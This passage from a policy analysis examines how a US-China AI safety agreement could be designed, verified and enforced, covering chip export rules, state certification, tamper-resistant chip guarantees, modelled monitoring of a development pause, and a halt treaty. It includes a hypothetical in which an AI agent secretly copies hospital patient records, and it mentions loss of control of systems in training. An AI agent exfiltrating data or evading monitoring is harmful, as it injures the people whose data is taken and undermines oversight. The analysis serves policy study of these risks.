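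Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose milestones on a schedule. The date would be hard to choose. If China is six to eight months behind, it would learn little from year-old American methods, while getting two-month-old methods would eliminate most of the lead. Safety tools are easier to offer because a containment method can be valuable to China without improving its models.

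Offering older chips is also unlikely to win many concessions from Beijing, which wants its companies to do without them. According to Mint, Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, an older AI chip, because China was developing its own.

China could also offer the leading state a side payment by extending the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. American industry needs these minerals, and the suspension was due to expire in late November, as NDTV reported. However, an extension would also tie an AI agreement to the trade dispute, and a quarrel over tariffs could then stop the warnings about AI accidents.

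### The chip rules of November 2026

American policy has recently moved away from such offers. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips (using chips in somebody else's data centre).

Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

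Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Frontier developers use many thousands of chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for Chinese companies, and that existing providers have 90 days to get a licence.

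The new rule requires licences but stops short of a ban, so the United States could grant licences in return for Chinese safeguards and refuse them if China broke its word. The licences would then serve as side payments. Washington has shown no sign of planning this. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, presented the rule as a way to limit access.

The rule also makes future American offers harder to believe. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department's export control bureau had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules. According to National Law Review, the bureau now says its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals to Chinese companies. A Chinese official offered rented computing might reasonably wonder how long the bureau would keep allowing it.

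### China's fear of a trap

Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes China's Foreign Ministry as saying the rule "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries" and reports that the ministry called it economic coercion. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. These are state positions in a state newspaper, but Jake Sullivan's remark about a trap suggests the worry isn't just propaganda.

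The United States already restricts chips to slow Chinese AI, so an official in Beijing can't easily tell a sincere safety proposal from another restriction. In the Bloomberg article NDTV carried, Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, said the Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice to compete strategically with China.

The terms of an agreement might reduce this fear, though friendly statements from an American president won't remove it. Both states' duties could begin on the same day and delay their models equally. The agreement could also match each extra Chinese duty with a specific American concession, such as a set number of computing licences, and suspend the duty if the United States withdrew the concession. China would then lose little by trying the agreement for a year.

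This arrangement works less well for open-weight models. If China held a model back while American companies signed up the same customers, it couldn't easily recover the users and influence it lost. It would probably want a larger payment for agreeing to hold models back, or a threshold so high that few models reach it.

### America's fear of giving away its lead

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, a Lawfare article, that the United States should keep its lead in AI and refuse binding limits. They say that this lead is central to the country's security and that rivals would use any limits on American companies to catch up or overtake them. They doubt that authoritarian governments would join a binding agreement, and they expect countries to cheat when they see a threat to their security or prosperity. Checking compliance would require access to models,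 data and code, which they think states are very unlikely to grant. They favour talks on AI safety as long as the result isn't binding.

Their point about catching up is persuasive against a treaty that caps what American developers may build, but less so against a duty to warn of accidents or protect model weights, which would hardly slow anyone. The point fits the Goldilocks effect, since a leader that feels safely ahead has little reason to share or hold back. Their claim that global agreements will never bind illiberal states is too strong. The Soviet Union kept to the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests because that suited its interests.

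They also doubted that AI was likely to create new biological or chemical threats, and they wrote before the agent incidents of 2026. A lead in AI does not protect Australia's Medicare portal or an American bank from an accident in a foreign laboratory. If the United States expects Chinese agents to become as troublesome as its own, it has a selfish reason to want Chinese companies to contain them.

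President Trump shares part of their objection. On 20 November he suggested that exports of advanced chips had been "destructive" and had helped other countries catch up, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. He also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad, but admitted he hadn't yet discussed this with his advisers. At the same press conference he said he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms. He seems willing to accept safety measures but unwilling to offer technology in exchange.

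Economic theory gives him some support. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models two countries that divide their resources between production and arms, and finds that the leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology, a category that includes AI.

The United States would be easier to persuade if its own companies already had to take the precautions in a treaty. The treaty would then require little more of them and hold their Chinese competitors to the same rules, much as the Basel accord made Japanese banks hold more capital. Most American safety rules are still voluntary, so the companies would currently see a treaty as a new burden.

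### Lagging states that are not rivals

Most lagging states have no frontier developer and no realistic prospect of one. In Stafford and Trager's terms, they can't credibly threaten to race, so the leader wouldn't offer them anything to stay out of the race. They also pose less of a military threat to the leader than China does, which makes it safer to share technology with them.

Lagging states can offer to help stop developers from evading an agreement. If the United States and China required safeguards, a careless developer might move to a country that didn't. Malaysia or Brazil could refuse to host it, report accidents in local data centres and apply the same release rules. In return they might want computing power, cheap access to models and help defending their hospitals and banks. Even a small state would gain from prompt warnings, since it may be unable to trace an attack by itself.

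So far the United States has relied more on penalties. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there that report what they receive. The Vanguard USA reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. The United States treats its allies more gently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't ban American chips in allied countries' data centres. Trump has also sought closer AI cooperation with India, Australia and Japan, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

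Penalties can stop a government from helping evaders, but they give it no reason to welcome the rules. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) warns that billions of people, especially in poorer countries, could miss out on AI's benefits, and that there is no systematic way to share them. A treaty could provide a way by giving members access that outsiders don't get, as nuclear suppliers did after 1974.

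Poorer states may still be wary of a deal between the United States and China, because each power wants their political support, and that competition helps them bargain for technology. Minnich (2025) points out in *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* that an agreement that lastingly reduced the tension could give both powers less reason to offer it. Indonesia or Kenya would therefore do well to get its share written into the treaty while the two powers still need its signature.

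## How would compliance be checked and enforced?

Washington can press Beijing by threatening to withdraw a computing licence only if it can tell whether China has kept its promises. Beijing also needs to be able to check American promises. Some duties are harder to check than others.

### What each duty requires others to see

| What a checker has to see | Duties | Where the evidence is | What it reveals about military work |
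|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has already happened | Warning of incidents | Mostly on the victim's own computers | Almost nothing |
| A developer's procedures | Shared tests, security of weights, safeguards before release | Company and regulator records, and the released model | Little |
| Computing use and capability | Limits on the most dangerous systems | Inside data centres | A great deal |

A victim can examine its own servers without needing anyone's permission or learning anything about the other state's armed forces. It may still struggle to work out whose agent got in.

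Safeguards are also fairly easy to check, because anyone with access to a released model can test it. British and American government testers have done this with Chinese open-weight models. Chinese testers have less access to the leading American models, which aren't sold in China. An agreement could give each side's testers accounts with the other's developers. Testing a released model doesn't show how a company guards its weights or what it did before the release, so a checker also needs records.

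Civilian records reveal little about defence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that national AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that governments frequently regulate these fields through unpublished documents. This protects military secrets, but inspectors who rely on civilian records might not notice if a developer moved a project to the ministry of defence.

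To check a limit on computing, a state has to know where its rival's chips are and what they are being used for. Armed forces use the same kinds of chips, so these checks face the same trade-off between transparency and security that makes military inspections difficult.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to check procedures without sending foreign inspectors into the leading companies. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, and it would leave out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. The scheme would work in four steps:

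1. The IAIO sets minimum safety standards with the help of regulators and companies.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises its companies.
3. The IAIO audits each state to see whether its law meets the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

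The standards could require licences for any model trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would have to turn away unlicensed developers, account for the chips it bought and report customers who train frontier models. The regulator could then compare a developer's account of its work with the data centre's.

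A thorough safety test may require access to a model's internal workings and training methods. Under this scheme, only the company's own government would see them, so the home regulator acts as a "firewall". States without the staff to run a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies directly.

Aviation already works much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from states that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force does similar audits for money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they admit that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. Ho and colleagues point out that such bodies only sometimes check whether a state enforces the rules it has adopted.

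The main weakness of the firewall is that a regulator that wants its national champion to win can pass a model that a foreign inspector would have failed. The regulator has less reason to do this when the model could also hurt people at home, so certification works better for shared harms than for military limits. But certification requires a regulator that can certify models, so China might qualify sooner than the United States, where most safety rules are voluntary.

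### Could an import ban work against the leading state?

Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, describes a basic and a strong form of enforcement. In the basic form, each certified state chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong form, a state must write the restrictions into its law before it can be certified. A state that kept trading with an uncertified state would then lose its own certificate, so the ban would hold unless several states agreed to drop it. Neither form requires a treaty, because states would act through their own trade laws. Trager and colleagues think world trade rules would probably allow the bans, as long as they were effective and no milder measure would work.

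Suppose ten states buy AI from the leading state, which earns 2 from each of them, and meeting the safety standard would cost it 5. (These numbers are invented.) It would ignore a ban by two of them, which would cost it 4, but would comply to avoid a ban by three, which would cost it 6. However, each state that bans its AI loses 3 for as long as it has to use the next best model, so each would prefer that others impose the ban. The strong form can solve this problem if trade with the other members is worth more than 3 to each state.

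If the leader moves further ahead, that figure of 3 rises, and eventually a large importer will choose American AI over its certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement. A ban therefore becomes less credible as the leading state's lead grows.

The United States could also retaliate, as it threatened to do over the global minimum tax, and it controls access to the most advanced chips, so an import ban seems unlikely to force it to join. A ban would be more useful once the United States was a member, against states that shelter careless developers. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that the scheme could begin with just a few major players.

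Even then, bans would work poorly against open-weight models. Customs officers can't tell by inspecting a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Auditors of sustainable timber solve a similar problem by following the wood through a chain of certified companies. Doing this for AI would require each company to record which models it used, and auditors would have no invoices to check those records against when a company had downloaded a model for free.

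### Guarantees built into chips

Some of the evidence about computing could come from the chips themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device that holds an AI chip and a "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor produces statements that outsiders can verify about what the AI chip has done or will do. For example, it might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the model. If someone tampered with the device, it would disable itself.

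Each state would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie consider three approaches:

- **Review an existing design.** This is quick, but reviewers can miss a subtle weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting such weaknesses in two American encryption standards.
- **Design a new one together.** Each side would have to justify every choice, which makes a hidden flaw harder to slip in.
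- **Use two processors, one from each side.** The device locks if their outputs differ. This might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. In one suggested check, they take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

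Inspecting a sample of devices would catch a single altered one only 0.1% of the time. Sampling gives some protection against a secret training project, which needs many chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that one altered device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, so sampling does little against theft.

The chips could report how they are used, or they could carry the agreed rules and block forbidden work. Blocking should make an agreement more stable because a state that decides to cheat gains less. It can't use its existing chips for forbidden work until it has broken their protections, which gives others time to respond. But a state would be accepting foreign rules inside its own computers. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips, and Chinese officials who already see American safety proposals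 as a trap would surely consider this risk.

Aarne and Petrie expect that a basic version could be used relatively quickly, but that high assurance would take longer. Security processors exist, but most are designed for lower stakes, and physical protection against tampering is less established than encryption. Chips without the device would need separate monitoring. By contrast, governments already know how to test released models and audit one another's regulators.

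Even perfect devices would not solve the problem of undeclared military chips. A report from 100,000 chips proves little about a state's compliance if its army has another 50,000 that it has not declared. The state would have to declare those too, or its rival would have to accept the risk.

### Why a limit gets harder to police

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two states that pause frontier development together. The follower starts six months behind, and both states go on adding chips, so computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same. But a secret project that begins later in the pause has more chips to work with, and overtakes the paused leader sooner:

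| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

(Catching up takes 12 months at first, not six, because the follower had been learning from the leader's progress and has less left to learn as it draws closer.)

The leader has to discover the project and restart its own work within this time. Let *C* be a state's payoff if both comply, *T* its payoff if it cheats and nobody responds in time, and *R* its payoff if both race. Monitoring that makes an average of *m* discoveries a month misses a cheat for *w* months with probability e^(−*mw*). A state that is caught in time gets *R*. It therefore complies if

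*C* ≥ (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* + e^(−*mw*) × *T*

which rearranges to

*m* ≥ (1/*w*) × ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

Halving the time available, *w*, doubles the monitoring needed, *m*. With Gan's values of *C* = 2.5, *T* = 3.2 and *R* = 1, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, with *w* in months. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27*m*, and neither state will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. The agreement therefore works only while *w* is at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months.

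Gan's other results show that how long an agreement stays workable depends heavily on the inputs. In a planned 36-month pause, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a state needs two months to restart after a discovery, the agreement stays workable until month 10.9. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

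The calculation also supports the argument for chips that block forbidden work. If these chips cut the payoff from successful cheating from 3.2 to 2.8, the minimum time falls from 6.9 to 3.3 months, which helps slightly more than halving the cost of monitoring would.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. At the start of the pause, monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but it might not reassure a government that fears defeat. The model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring exposes, and that exposure would probably shorten a real agreement.

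On the other hand, the model may overestimate the benefit of cheating. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats throughout the 36 months overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

Hidden progress also limits agreements in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but both results are about states that hold back development. A state that ignores a duty to warn of accidents avoids some embarrassment, but having more chips doesn't turn that into a growing advantage over its rival.

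### What a complete halt would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, has drafted an agreement to stop it from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

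These limits are so low that inspectors would have to find nearly all of the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of about 16 H100 chips, worth some $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant devices could do some of their work.

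The draft also bans research that could lead towards superintelligence, because better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same computing power. States would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If a state or group defied the ban, members could start with sanctions and visa bans, then move on to disrupting the project by other means.

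A treaty on shared harms needs almost none of the checking and enforcement that a halt to superintelligence development requires. It needs no worldwide count of chips, permanent inspectors or policing of ideas. It can also leave out military computing, which a halt must cover because a superintelligence built in an army laboratory would be as dangerous as one built by a company.

However, a narrow treaty can't prevent the disaster that Scher and colleagues fear. A company could report every accident, guard its weights and pass every agreed test, and still lose control of a system in training. If that is the main danger, a treaty on warnings and safeguards would make risky AI development more orderly but wouldn't stop it.

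They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for their draft, and that further progress in AI would make it less effective. They also estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. So even the broadest agreement between the United States and China would soon depend on other states.

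### A suspected incident that nobody reported

Suppose a hospital group in Shanghai discovers in May that an AI agent copied patient records in March. The traffic came from a data centre in Virginia. The United States and China have agreed to the draft notification clause, but no warning has arrived.

The hospital's logs show when the agent got in, which files it opened and which addresses it used. They may also suggest that it was an AI agent, if it worked faster than a person could. But they don't show who in the United States knew about it, and there are four possible explanations:

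- The developer hasn't noticed, as OpenAI at first didn't in the Australian case. The American government has then broken no duty to warn.
- The developer noticed and told nobody. The company has broken the rules, but its government may not know.
- The American government knew and kept quiet, which violates the agreement.
- An American intelligence agency did it on purpose, and the clause doesn't cover that.

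China would first send the times and addresses to the American technical office and ask for an explanation. The office could ask the data centre who was renting those machines, and then ask the developer for its logs. The agreement should set a deadline, perhaps three days for a first answer. There is a precedent in aviation, where the international body can send a state a "mandatory information request" about its safety oversight.

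China might not want to show Washington all its evidence, because doing so could reveal how it monitors its networks. It could give the evidence to a few trusted experts instead. The IAEA began to accept intelligence from governments after inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear programme they had missed. According to Trager and colleagues, the agency limited access to a small number of staff, made them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished leaks, while remaining able to judge for itself whether the material was true.

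If the answer is late or doesn't fit the logs, China has several possible responses:

1. Raise the case at the next joint review and ask for the developer's full records.
2. Publish the evidence, which would embarrass the company and warn other possible victims.
3. Suspend a concession that it made in return for American duties, such as an extra safeguard on its own models.
4. Leave the agreement.

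The United States would be foolish to stop sending its own warnings, because American hospitals would suffer and American companies would have even less reason to be open.

An import ban would give China little leverage, because China would have almost no imports to ban. Australia would have more leverage. It could bar one company's agents from government contracts until the company produced its logs, and other customers might follow. Britain similarly stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, after the crash of a Russian airliner that had taken off from there. A threat to act against one airport or one product is more believable than a threat to ban a whole country's AI.

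The UN Security Council would be no help to either country, because the United States and China can both veto its decisions.

Penalties should leave a developer better off reporting an incident than hiding it. Suppose a developer that reports loses 2 units in embarrassment and repairs, while one that hides the incident loses 5 if the victim finds out and nothing otherwise. Hiding is then the better choice for the developer if the chance of discovery is below 40%. Raising the loss for discovered concealment to 20 lowers that threshold to 10%. A government could also promise not to fine companies that report promptly, which would reduce the loss from reporting.

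None of this would let China rule out the fourth explanation, because American intelligence agencies would remain outside the agreement and no regulator could vouch for them. If the US government replied within days and sent a developer's logs that matched the hospital's, an accident would look much more likely. If it said no civilian company was responsible, China couldn't tell whether the system belonged to a spy agency or to a company that had lied to the government.
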